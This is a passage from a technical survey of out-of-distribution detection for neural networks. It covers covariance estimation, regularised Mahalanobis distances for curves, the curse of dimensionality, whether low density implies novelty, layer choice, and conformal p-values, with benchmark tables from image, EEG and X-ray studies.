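Reconstruction error from kernel principal components does the opposite, ignoring the main directions and keeping the rest. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* also adjusts only the remaining directions, on the grounds that a detector should preserve the information in the main ones. A direction in which ID inputs hardly vary may contain only noise, or it may be where an unfamiliar input stands out most, and a developer can't tell which from the size of the variance.

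#### Outliers in the training data

Mislabelled or corrupted training images can also distort a covariance matrix. The minimum covariance determinant estimator is designed to exclude them by using only the subset of points, often little more than half, whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. Finding this subset takes a lot of computation in high dimensions. The subset can also be too small, since half of 1,300 examples is 650, which is too few for an invertible covariance matrix of 1,024 features.

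In Maciejewski and colleagues' simulations, this estimator widened the gap between training and test distances, even with more than five points per feature. Their data contained no outliers, so the simulations measure the drawback of robustness but not its benefit. The estimators that Talur and colleagues call robust use shrinkage, which stabilises a covariance estimated from few examples but does not identify outliers.

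### A regularised distance for curves

Curves are the extreme case of this problem. A child's height as a function of age has a value at every moment, so it has infinitely many coordinates. Let λ_j be the variance along eigenvector j and a_j the curve's coordinate in that direction, relative to the mean. The squared Mahalanobis distance would be the sum of a_j²/λ_j over all j. Each term averages 1, so if the curves are normally distributed, the sum diverges even for a curve drawn from that distribution.

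Berrendero, Bueno-Larraz and Cuevas (2020), in *On Mahalanobis Distance in Functional Settings*, solve this by smoothing the curves first. Smoothing multiplies the coordinate a_j by λ_j/(λ_j + α), which barely affects directions with a large variance and nearly removes those with a small one. The squared distance between the smoothed curve and the smoothed mean is

M_α² = Σ_j λ_j a_j² / (λ_j + α)²

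The table shows how much weight a squared deviation receives when α = 0.01.

| Variance λ_j | Mahalanobis, 1/λ_j | Constant added to the diagonal, 1/(λ_j + α) | Smoothed, λ_j/(λ_j + α)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 99 | 0.98 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.01 |

Adding a constant to the diagonal only limits the weight of low-variance directions, whereas smoothing removes most of it. The smoothed distance is therefore more stable, but it barely increases when an input is unusual only in those directions. Unlike the original distance, it changes when a coordinate is stretched, though rotations and reflections still leave it unchanged. *Infinite-dimensional Mahalanobis Distance with Applications to Kernelized Novelty Detection* describes a broader framework that includes distances for curves and allows directions with no variance.

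Berrendero and colleagues prove that, for a fixed α and curves with finite fourth moments, the error of the estimated distance shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4). The exponent is independent of the number of coordinates because they estimate the regularised distance, which leaves out most of what would be hard to estimate.

They tested the distance on simulated sets of 100 curves, each measured at 50 points, and estimated the covariance with the minimum covariance determinant. When 5% of the curves were outliers, the distance found at least 99.8% of them in each of the three simulations. When 20% were outliers, it found 14%, 95% and 75% of them. They acknowledge that many outliers bias the covariance estimate, which makes the outliers look normal.

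The method sets its outlier threshold by simulating a normal distribution, so the threshold is also unreliable for non-normal data. On the measured heights of 93 children, the method flagged 20 as outliers, even with α tuned to make the distances look more normal. The distribution of distances had two separate peaks, so the flagged children look more like a second group than a set of errors.

### How fast density estimates improve

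A covariance matrix for 1,024 features has about half a million distinct entries. A density without a fixed formula is not limited to a set number of parameters, so estimating it requires far more data.

For a kernel density estimate with bandwidth h, the error has two sources. Averaging over a neighbourhood of width h blurs the density, which adds a squared error proportional to h⁴ if the density is smooth. A neighbourhood of that width also contains a number of points proportional to nh^d, so random variation adds an error proportional to 1/(nh^d). Widening the bandwidth increases the blurring and decreases the random variation. The best compromise is h proportional to n^(−1/(4+d)), which gives a squared error proportional to

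n^(−4/(4+d))

With 1.28 million examples, this factor is about 0.00001 in one dimension, 0.05 in 15 dimensions and 0.95 in 1,024. Halving the error takes about 27 times as many examples in 15 dimensions and 2²⁵⁷ times as many in 1,024. The formula ignores constants, which can be large and also depend on the dimension, so the figures indicate how the error shrinks with more data but not its size.

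Nearest-neighbour methods have the same problem. Ghosal and colleagues consider 50,000 points spread evenly over a cube in 2,048 dimensions. A cube containing ten of them must be 99.6% as wide as the whole, so the nearest neighbours are not near in any useful sense. In five dimensions, it would be only 18% as wide.

### When the data have few local directions

Nearest-neighbour methods detect OOD inputs well in practice, so network features cannot be spread out across all the dimensions of the feature space. If the features lie close to a smooth m-dimensional surface within that space, the number of training points within a small radius h grows like h^m. The error in estimating the density along the surface then shrinks like n^(−4/(4+m)), where n is the number of training points. With m = 15, this factor is 0.05, regardless of how many coordinates the features have.

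This requires the surface to be nearly flat across the neighbourhood and the features to lie much closer to it than the neighbourhood is wide. The first condition is hard to meet even in 15 dimensions. Sun and colleagues used 1,000 neighbours for ImageNet. If 1.28 million points filled a 15-dimensional cube evenly, a smaller cube containing 1,000 of them would be 62% as wide as the whole. Estimates of local intrinsic dimension help to judge how favourable the features are, but they average over neighbourhoods that may be large.

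A low intrinsic dimension also does little to help neighbour distances detect inputs that lie off the surface, where many OOD inputs should be. Suppose that the usual neighbour is 0.6 away along the surface, and that ID features deviate from the surface with a standard deviation of about 0.01. An input displaced by 0.1 at a right angle to the surface is then ten standard deviations out, but its distance to the neighbour is √(0.6² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.608, an increase of 1.4%. Normal variation in neighbour distances could easily hide that increase.

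A Mahalanobis distance detects this input if the surface is flat, because the variance at right angles to the surface is tiny. On a curved surface, those directions change from place to place, and a single covariance averages over them. Estimating a separate covariance around each input does not solve the problem. Fifty neighbours vary in at most 49 directions, so in 1,024 dimensions they provide no information about the variance in the other 975.

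### Concentration of distances

Distances also become nearly equal in high dimensions. Ghosal and colleagues cite a 1999 result by Beyer and others that, under broad conditions, the difference between the distances to the farthest and nearest of a set of random points becomes negligible compared with the nearest distance.

The squared distance between two standard normal points in d dimensions averages 2d, with a standard deviation of √(8d). In 1,024 dimensions, the distance is therefore about 45, with a standard deviation of about 1. Among 1.28 million training points, the nearest to a typical new point would be about 41 away and the farthest about 49.

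OOD inputs can still be detectable when distances concentrate. If they differ from ID inputs by a quarter of a standard deviation in every feature, a Mahalanobis detector with the exact covariance would have an AUROC of about 55% with 16 features and 83% with 1,024, because evidence accumulates across features faster than noise. If they instead differ by four standard deviations in a single feature, the AUROC falls from about 92% with 16 features to 60% with 1,024. High dimension harms detection when most features carry no information about the difference, as in Ren and colleagues' simulation of the relative Mahalanobis score.

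### Subspace nearest neighbours

Ghosal and colleagues try to reduce the influence of irrelevant features by changing how the network learns. In their method, subspace nearest neighbours, the network computes each class score by multiplying each feature by its weight for that class and adding only the s largest products. If the products are 3, 1, −2 and 0.5 and s is 2, the score is 4 instead of the usual 2.5. The selected features can differ between classes and inputs.

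After training, the detector works exactly like the ordinary nearest-neighbour method. The network must be trained from scratch, so the detector is not post-hoc, but this training took slightly less time than standard training.

The table shows results for a DenseNet-101 with 342 features. The CIFAR-100 tests use six OOD sets, which do not include the near-OOD set CIFAR-10.

| ID data and OOD group | Nearest neighbours, FPR95 (%) | Subspace version, FPR95 (%) | Nearest neighbours, AUROC (%) | Subspace version, AUROC (%) |
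|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 58.3 | 50.1 | 87.9 | 89.8 |
| CIFAR-10, far | 18.5 | 15.0 | 96.4 | 97.2 |
| CIFAR-100, six sets | 47.2 | 31.3 | 85.3 | 90.8 |

The gain on CIFAR-100 is large, and classification accuracy also rose, from 75.1% to 75.6%. On near-OOD images for CIFAR-10, however, the subspace version only matched the energy score of an ordinary network. Ghosal and colleagues report consistent gains over plain nearest neighbours on a 100-class version of ImageNet.

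On CIFAR-100, training with the most relevant quarter of the features gave an FPR95 of 31.3%, a random quarter gave 42.2%, and the least relevant quarter gave 64.0%. Even the random quarter improved on the ordinary network's 47.2%, so part of the gain may come from a general regularising effect. Using 5% of the features worked less well than using 25%.

It is less clear that the method works by overcoming high dimension, as its title suggests. The distance at test time still uses all 342 features. The supporting theorem bounds the error of the neighbour estimate by a term proportional to

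(k/n)^(1/m) + k^(−1/2)

where m is the number of features. With k = 20 and n = 50,000, reducing m from 342 to a quarter of that lowers the first part only from 0.98 to 0.91. Such a small change in an upper bound cannot account for a drop of 16 points in FPR95.

The Mahalanobis score should also benefit from fewer irrelevant features. With the subspace-trained network, its FPR95 fell from 44.6% to 34.7% on CIFAR-10, but only from 56.9% to 55.1% on CIFAR-100, where the nearest-neighbour score improved most. Training seems to have rearranged the features in a way that particularly suits neighbour distances.

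### The empty centre and two-sided tests

In high dimensions, even a perfectly estimated normal density is highest in a region where samples almost never fall. The squared length of a standard normal vector with 1,024 features has a mean of 1,024 and a standard deviation of about 45, so nearly all samples lie in a thin shell, called the typical set, at a distance of about 32 from the centre. The density at the centre is about 10²²² times higher than in the shell, but the region around the centre is so small that the chance of a sample lying within half the usual distance is below one in 10¹⁴¹.

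The Mahalanobis score is zero at the centre, so the detector rates the centre as the most typical input possible, even though the distribution never produces that point. The density ratio and the tail probability also rate it as the most typical, because they too follow the density.

A two-sided test rejects inputs that are too close to the mean or too far from it. For 1,024 normal features, it would accept squared distances between about 937 and 1,115, a range that covers 95% of in-distribution inputs. The average of two feature vectors from the same class has a squared distance of about 512 from the class mean, so a two-sided test rejects it, although a one-sided test would accept it. The same could apply to images whose feature vectors have small norms.

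The extra protection makes distant inputs harder to detect, because it raises the upper threshold from about 1,100 to 1,115. For inputs shifted by eight standard deviations in one direction, the detection rate falls from about 40% to 29%.

Whether a lower distance threshold is worthwhile depends on how many directions matter in practice. In 15 dimensions, about one sample in 640 lies within half the usual distance of the centre, so a point there is unusual but possible, and it might be an especially clear example of its class. If a lower threshold is used, the spread of held-out ID distances is a better guide to its value than the chi-squared distribution.

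A two-sided test also checks only the sum of the squared coordinates. A whitened feature vector with 32 in its first coordinate and 0 in all the others is 32 standard deviations from the centre in that coordinate, but its squared distance is 1,024, in the middle of the accepted range. Testing each of the 1,024 coordinates separately, with a limit of about 4.1 standard deviations to keep false alarms near 5%, would flag this vector. The coordinates have to be chosen before seeing the sample, because every typical sample is about 32 standard deviations from the centre along its own direction.

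## Whether low density means that an input is out of distribution

Mixture models, flows, nearest neighbours and kernels all try to describe the training features more accurately than a normal distribution does. The expectation that this improves detection has three premises:

1. OOD inputs lie where the true density of ID inputs is low.
2. A more accurate estimate of that density detects more OOD inputs.
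3. The features preserve whatever distinguishes OOD inputs from ID ones.

Each premise holds in some settings and fails in others.

### The best score depends on the alternative

Suppose a developer knew both the density p of ID inputs and the density q of OOD inputs. The Neyman–Pearson lemma would then settle which score to use. Among all rules that reject at most 5% of ID inputs, the one that catches the most OOD inputs rejects those with the largest ratio

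q(x) / p(x)

The same is true for any other limit on false alarms, so no other score has a higher AUROC.

If OOD inputs are spread evenly over a bounded region, q is constant there, so the ratio q/p is largest where p is smallest, and ranking by low density is optimal. The optimality theorems of Ray and of Sun and colleagues both assume an alternative of this kind. For most other alternatives, a different ranking is better.

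*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives a one-dimensional example in which ID inputs follow N(0, 1) and OOD inputs follow N(2, 1). The ratio of the OOD density to the ID density is exp(2x − 2), which grows with x, so the best detector rejects large values and accepts very negative ones. Its AUROC is 92.1%. The true ID density is the same at −3 and 3, and using it as the score gives an AUROC of 85.5%. A developer who wrongly modelled the ID inputs as N(−1, 1) would get 91.9%, because the model's mean happens to be shifted away from the OOD inputs.

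Scoring inputs by low density can also rank ID inputs as more anomalous than OOD inputs. If ID inputs follow N(0, 1) and OOD inputs follow N(0, 0.25), the OOD inputs concentrate near zero, where the ID density is highest, and scoring by the true ID density gives an AUROC of 29.5%. With 100 independent features of this kind, the AUROC is practically zero. ID inputs then have squared distances from the mean of about 100 and almost never have squared distances near 25, as the OOD inputs do. The OOD inputs therefore meet the formal definition of OOD, which concerns probability mass, even though the ID density is higher where they fall than in the typical set.

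### Densities depend on the coordinates

A linear change of coordinates preserves the ranking of points by density, but a nonlinear change can alter it, because stretching the space in one place lowers the density there.

For example, let x follow an exponential distribution with density e^(−x). The density at x = 0.001 is about 148 times the density at x = 5. If someone records log x instead, which contains the same information, the density becomes x·e^(−x), and x = 5 is now about 34 times as dense as x = 0.001. Recording u = 1 − e^(−x) also preserves the information, but the distribution becomes uniform between 0 and 1, so all inputs have the same density.

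Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show how general the problem is. In one dimension, choose any continuous function s(x) that stays above some positive constant, and define

f(x) = ∫₀ˣ p(t) / s(t) dt

The slope of f is p/s, so the density in the new coordinate is p divided by p/s, which is s. A change of coordinates can therefore give every point any density we choose. In more dimensions, changing a single coordinate is enough. Testing for typicality instead of high density does not help, because in coordinates where the density is uniform, every point has the average log-density.

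Fixing the shape of the distribution does not help either. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, in two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of two chosen points without changing the overall distribution. Their construction maps the data to a uniform distribution over a cube, rotates a small ball containing both points, and maps the cube back. The rotation is 180° at the points' distance from the ball's centre and smaller towards its edge, which swaps the points without changing any volume. So even if a network's features are perfectly normal, unfamiliar inputs need not be far from the mean in Mahalanobis distance.

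They also construct an example in which about 99.9% of pixels are shades of black, spread over a cube of colours with volume 1,000. The other 0.1% or so are white, within a cube of volume 1, so black and white have the same density. (The printed share of white pixels, 1001⁻³, appears to be a misprint for 1/1001.) A viewer would pick out the few white pixels as unusual, but a test for low density would flag only a dark grey that is even rarer.

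Le Lan and Dinh conclude that an anomaly detector should give the same answer in any coordinates, at least with unlimited data. This principle is debatable, since developers do not choose coordinates to mislead a detector. A classifier also limits the choice of coordinates, because its last layer computes class scores as linear functions of the features, and most nonlinear changes would break that relation. But training hardly constrains how features vary in directions that do not affect the class scores. The choice of coordinates also matters in practice. Janiak and colleagues rescaled feature lengths by an adjustable amount, which is usually a nonlinear change of coordinates, and this altered detection.

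The ratio q/p doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates, because a change of coordinates rescales both densities by the same factor. The relative Mahalanobis score is a ratio of this kind, with the background Gaussian as q. To use such a ratio, a developer has to guess how OOD inputs are distributed. Using p alone also implies a guess, that OOD inputs are uniform in whatever coordinates the network produces.

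### Generative models that prefer unfamiliar inputs

In 2019, Eric Nalisnick and colleagues reported that generative models trained on CIFAR-10 assigned higher densities to images of house numbers than to photographs like those in the training set. These densities had at first seemed an obvious basis for detection, because generative models learn the distribution of whole images. According to Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, other groups repeated the finding many times.

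Some researchers later blamed the models. In 2020, Polina Kirichenko and colleagues pointed to the architecture of normalising flows. In 2021, Lily Zhang, Mark Goldstein and Rajesh Ranganath argued that the distributions of photographs and house numbers do not overlap, so a perfect model of the photographs would give house numbers zero density and the error must come from estimation. Le Lan and Dinh replied that adding even slight Gaussian noise to either data set makes the distributions overlap everywhere.

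Other explanations concern the inputs. Joan Serrà and colleagues found that densities were higher for images that compress to smaller files, and among the highest for images of a single colour. Nalisnick and colleagues suggested a typicality test, a two-sided test on the log-density.

The case of N(0, 1) and N(0, 0.25) shows that such a failure can happen without estimation error. If simple images vary less than the training images in most directions, they are closer to the centre of the distribution, and even a perfect model would give them high densities. It remains unclear how much of the original finding each explanation accounts for.

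### Detectors on brain recordings

Bomatter and Gouk tested both kinds of detector on electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record electrical activity from the scalp. They trained a classifier to distinguish normal from abnormal recordings, and a flow-based generative model on the same recordings without labels. To create OOD inputs, they altered the test recordings to mimic accidental errors, such as a wrong sampling rate or swapped channels.

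The table shows AUROC in per cent for recordings from more than 2,300 people, using the last setting listed for each alteration. The first two scores use the classifier and the others use the generative model. SITN, a method developed by the same researchers, maps a recording back to the noise from which the model would generate it and tests whether that noise looks like a sample from a standard normal distribution.

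| Alteration | Mahalanobis | Softmax confidence | Density | Typicality | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled at 200 Hz instead of 100 Hz | 65.4 | 38.3 | 14.3 | 81.6 | 98.9 |
| All channels shuffled | 77.5 | 52.6 | 82.3 | 72.6 | 94.2 |
| Different reference electrodes | 78.6 | 75.2 | 94.0 | 91.9 | 99.6 |
| Slow activity removed (below 8 Hz) | 28.5 | 44.6 | 36.7 | 54.6 | 87.2 |
| Fast activity removed (above 15 Hz) | 54.1 | 51.1 | 1.6 | 97.5 | 99.0 |

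Removing fast activity makes a recording smoother, and the model gives the smoother version a higher density than the original in almost every comparison. Completely flat segments received the highest densities. When Bomatter and Gouk gave the model more training data, its density became worse at detecting the wrong sampling rate. This is direct evidence against the premise that better density estimates detect more out-of-distribution inputs.

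The Mahalanobis score did better than the other classifier-based scores on the first three alterations but fell well below chance when slow activity was missing. On a second set of recordings, from 1,122 people, its AUROC for this alteration was 15.3%. The score still separates the two groups, but in the wrong direction, because the altered recordings move closer to the class means. This may be because losing part of the signal leaves them with weak activations and short feature vectors, as with the simple synthetic images that Mahalanobis detectors accept. The study used unnormalised features and did not test this explanation.

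Reversing the score would improve detection of this alteration but worsen it for the others. SITN did best in every row, perhaps because it examines more than the length of the noise vector. However, the same researchers designed the method and the benchmark. All five alterations also change the recording process, so the results provide little evidence about detecting new medical conditions.

### When a worse fit detects more

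Li and colleagues found a similar conflict in classifier features. They fitted one Gaussian per class to the ImageNet features of a ResNet-50, then moved the covariance step by step towards the identity matrix. The fit to ID data worsened with each step, while detection improved. They also found that, for generative models of faces, better densities for ID images did not reliably improve detection of CIFAR-10 images.

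The covariance result is consistent with the Neyman–Pearson argument. Whitening gives every direction equal influence, including hundreds in which ID inputs barely vary. If OOD inputs differ from ID inputs mainly in the directions with large variance, a distance that gives those directions more weight will detect OOD inputs better, whatever the true covariance is. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) derives a mechanism by which whitening harms detection and cites this experiment as independent support.

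The result does not generalise to every network. The plain Mahalanobis score is unusually poor with ResNet-50 features, so almost any change might improve it. On the normalised features of SwinV2-B, a score using the estimated covariance clearly outperformed cosine similarity, which ignores covariance. A more accurate description of the features can therefore help or harm detection, depending on where the OOD inputs lie.

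### Learning from ID data alone

No detector trained only on ID data can perform well against every OOD distribution. Suppose that a detector accepts 95% of ID inputs. Take a small part B of the accepted region that contains 1% of ID inputs, and let all OOD inputs come from B. The detector catches none of them, although a rule that rejects only inputs in B would catch them all and reject just 1% of ID inputs. ID data contain no information about which region the OOD inputs come from, so collecting more ID data does not help.

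Fang, Li and Liu (2024) study whether out-of-distribution detection can be learned in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*. They use PAC (probably approximately correct) learning theory, in which a task is learnable if a learner with enough data can get close to the best possible error with high probability. They identify a necessary condition for learnability and prove that detection cannot be learned in several settings. They also find that some of the assumptions behind these impossibility theorems may not hold in practice.

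Overlap between the ID and OOD distributions makes detection harder, because the rule with the fewest errors then depends on how common OOD inputs are, and this cannot be estimated from ID training data.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach more positive conclusions in several cases by requiring only non-uniform learnability. Uniform learnability requires one sample size to be enough for every problem in a class, while non-uniform learnability lets the necessary size vary between problems. Suppose all inputs lie in a bounded region and a gap always separates in-distribution from OOD inputs. If the gap can be arbitrarily small, no single number of training examples is enough for all problems. But for any particular gap, a detector that rejects inputs beyond some radius from every training point will eventually succeed,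 provided the radius shrinks slowly as the training set grows.

This kind of guarantee is of limited use to a developer, who does not know how large the gap is and so cannot tell whether the training set is large enough. The gap must also exist in the features that the detector uses.

### Inputs with the same features

If two inputs have the same features, a detector that uses only those features gives them the same score. Replacing the normal distribution with a mixture, a kernel density estimate or the exact density of the features does not change this.

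Training does little to make a classifier keep information that does not help to separate its classes. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to classify CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. This task did not require the information that distinguishes cats from dogs. When they tested the network on dogs, the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with those of the cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 53.7%.

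To see how much information larger networks keep, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate ID from OOD features, using examples of both. On ImageNet-OOD, a set of images without ImageNet classes, its AUROC was more than five points below 100% even for DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data. A nonlinear detector could do better, so their claim that this shortfall is irreducible for any feature-based detector is too strong. For example, if OOD features formed a shell around the ID features, a linear classifier would have an AUROC of about 50%, while the Mahalanobis distance could reach 100%. In their experiments, however, the linear classifier consistently beat the best of the six detectors they compared.

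Much of the remaining gap came from irrelevant directions. Keeping only the principal components that worked best for a given OOD set raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But choosing those components required OOD examples, and the choice did not transfer to other OOD sets. With a small vision transformer, the 32 components that helped detect ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and iNaturalist plants.

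*MOOD* (2026) reports an extreme case for networks that predict properties of materials. Across 264 settings, every detector that did not use OOD examples had a median AUROC within one percentage point of chance. Even with training on both in-distribution and OOD examples, linear classifiers averaged only 54.3% and small neural networks 54.2%. The neural networks did no better than the linear classifiers, which suggests that the features contain little usable information about the shift in most of these settings and that a better distance would not have helped.

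### The choice of layer

Earlier layers may retain information that the last layer has lost. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, measured the Mahalanobis score after every operation in networks trained on chest X-rays. In a first experiment, they added grey squares or white rings to the images. The two artefacts were easiest to detect at different depths, and weighting the layers to suit one made the other harder to detect.

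They then tested real differences between training and test data. One network was trained on patients without medical devices and tested on patients with pacemakers, and another was trained only on men and tested on women. The table shows AUROC in per cent.

| Score | Pacemakers, ResNet-18 | Pacemakers, VGG16 | Women, ResNet-18 | Women, VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 58.4 | 58.3 | 57.0 | 56.6 |
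| Mahalanobis, last hidden layer | 57.1 | 55.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |
| Sum over layers | 64.5 | 66.0 | 64.3 | 63.0 |
| Sum without the last hidden layer | 71.4 | 67.4 | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| Best single layer | 75.1 | 76.4 | 72.2 | 76.3 |

The detector can hardly detect a pacemaker at the usual layer. It does much better at the best layer, but the researchers needed OOD examples to identify that layer. The sum without the last hidden layer requires no OOD examples at test time, although the decision to omit that layer was based on these results.

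These figures seem to conflict with the OpenOOD results of Zhang and colleagues, in which combining layers made detection much worse than using the last layer alone. The type of OOD input probably explains the difference. OpenOOD tests mostly for new kinds of object, which the last layer represents best because it has to distinguish objects. The X-ray network learned to recognise a disease that has little to do with pacemakers, so its last layer can discard information about them.

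Anthony and Kamnitsas suggest running several detectors at different depths and rejecting an input if any of them flags it. Four detectors with thresholds tuned on both OOD tasks reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on ID and OOD inputs) of 71.4%, compared with 68.1% for an optimised weighted sum. They present this as an upper bound, since nobody can tune thresholds on unknown artefacts. Combining detectors also raises the false alarm rate. If each of four independent detectors rejects 5% of ID inputs, together they reject 18.5%, so each needs a stricter threshold.

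### Do feature-based detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues combine these failures into a general argument. A feature-based detector tests whether an input's features are far from those seen in training, while the user wants to know whether the input came from another distribution. They argue that these are fundamentally different questions and that no change of score can turn a test for the first into a test for the second.

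They also examine the most direct remedy, training the network on examples of unknown inputs. They trained a ResNet-18 on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as a third, "unknown" class. It classified bottles and cans as unknown but failed on hamsters and mice, which resemble the known classes more than they resemble cups and skyscrapers. Training another network to be uncertain about a set of outliers improved detection on most tests with new classes, but lowered its accuracy by more than ten points on ordinary images with altered appearance.

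Distance-based detection can still work in practice. The first premise fails for some alternatives, but the alternatives that occur in practice are not chosen to defeat a detector. Detectors that use Mahalanobis scores with normalised features, built without any OOD examples, reject most OOD images on many benchmarks. The three-class network is also an unusually hard case. A network trained on a thousand classes, or pretrained on a much larger dataset, needs features that separate many more kinds of object, and Li and colleagues themselves recommend extensive pretraining.

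Some reported failures come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* describes a benchmark that included one training class in its OOD set. Correcting this raised a detector's AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%. The paper still finds a gap between detectors that use only ID data and classifiers trained on both ID and OOD data, so it partly supports the criticism.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier defend the distance more directly. Normalisation corrected much of the Mahalanobis score's poor performance on ImageNet, so they suggest that the problem was the shape of the features and not the principle. If so, a developer might be able to choose a suitable detector by measuring the features. They trained a model to do this from eight measurements of how tightly and symmetrically the classes cluster, using no OOD data from the new network. When they moved from one convolutional architecture to another,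 the model's shortlists closed 55% to 80% of the gap between the best single fixed choice and the best available detector.

This result is less useful in practice than it appears. Each shortlist contained about eight of the 22 detectors. Each list was scored by its best detector, which a developer could not identify without OOD examples. Random lists of the same size achieved more than half of the reduction, and on 47 ImageNet networks they did about as well as the predicted lists.

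Stronger networks have not removed the problem so far. On the mislabelled ImageNet images that Rozumnyi and colleagues collected, the best detector for each of eight networks had an FPR95 between 64.4% and 80.2%. The lowest figure came from DINOv3-7B, a very large pretrained network, with a relative version of Mahalanobis++. Mahalanobis-type scores were best for six of the eight networks. But for the two networks at the ends of that range, the best detector led the next by less than three points, so changing the network mattered far more than changing the score.

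A score that detects OOD inputs poorly can still help predict mistakes. Bomatter and Gouk measured how rejecting inputs affected their EEG classifier's accuracy on the remaining recordings. "Mixed" means equal numbers of ordinary recordings and recordings with the wrong sampling rate.

| Inputs rejected by | Ordinary recordings, kept (%) | Accuracy (%) | Mixed recordings, kept (%) | Accuracy (%) |
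|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 100.0 | 80.5 | 100.0 | 67.5 |
| Softmax confidence | 88.1 | 83.8 | 89.2 | 69.3 |
| SITN | 98.5 | 80.8 | 49.5 | 80.7 |
| Both | 86.9 | 84.1 | 43.7 | 84.1 |

Softmax confidence identified difficult cases among the ordinary recordings but gave almost no protection against the wrong sampling rate, while SITN did the reverse. A system that has to avoid both kinds of mistake therefore benefits from a separate score for each. None of the inputs in these tests were designed to fool the detector. Deliberate attacks can defeat the scores, as Fort (2022) found for both the plain and the relative Mahalanobis distance in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*.

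### Conformal p-values

One part of the probabilistic interpretation, the share of ID inputs that a threshold will reject, doesn't require any assumption about the shape of the feature distribution. The chi-squared distribution gives this share for normal data, and conformal p-values provide a similar guarantee for any score.

A developer computes the scores s₁, …, s_n of n ID inputs that played no part in training the network or fitting the detector. For a new input with score s, where larger means more unfamiliar, the conformal p-value is

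p = (1 + number of held-out scores that are at least s) / (n + 1)

This is the formula used earlier to estimate the tail probability of a density, applied here to any score. The detector rejects the input if p is at most 5%.

The guarantee requires only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the n held-out inputs and the new one is equally probable. Independent samples from one distribution are exchangeable. Under this condition, the score of a new ID input is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. With 1,000 held-out inputs, the detector rejects the new input when fewer than 50 of them score as high or higher. An ID input must therefore rank in the top 50 of 1,001 to be rejected, which has a probability of 4.995%. Ties can only lower this probability.

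The guarantee is an average over possible held-out sets. With 1,000 held-out inputs, the true false-alarm rate varies around 5% from set to set, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. With only ten, the smallest possible p-value is 1/11, or about 9.1%, so a 5% test would never reject any input.

Conformal p-values can also limit false alarms within each class. The developer computes one p-value per class by comparing the input's distance from that class with the distances of the class's held-out members, and rejects the input only if every p-value is at most 5%. An ID input from any class then has at most a 5% chance of rejection, so a wide class no longer receives nearly all the false alarms. However, each comparison uses a smaller sample, which raises the lowest possible p-value. With 50 held-out images per class, as in ImageNet's validation set, that minimum is about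 2%.

Exchangeability often fails in practice. Two-second segments of one person's EEG resemble each other, so held-out segments from people in the training set would give a misleading threshold for new patients. Bomatter and Gouk avoided this by keeping all of a person's segments in the same part of the data. They aimed to reject 1% of ordinary recordings with SITN and rejected 1.5%. Part of the excess may come from differences between people, because thousands of segments from a few hundred people contain less independent information than the same number of segments each from a different person.

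A detector can have valid p-values and still fail to separate OOD inputs from ID inputs. If the score were a random number, a 5% test would reject 5% of both. A 5% test based on the Mahalanobis score would probably reject a smaller share of the altered EEGs, which lack slow activity, than of the ordinary ones.
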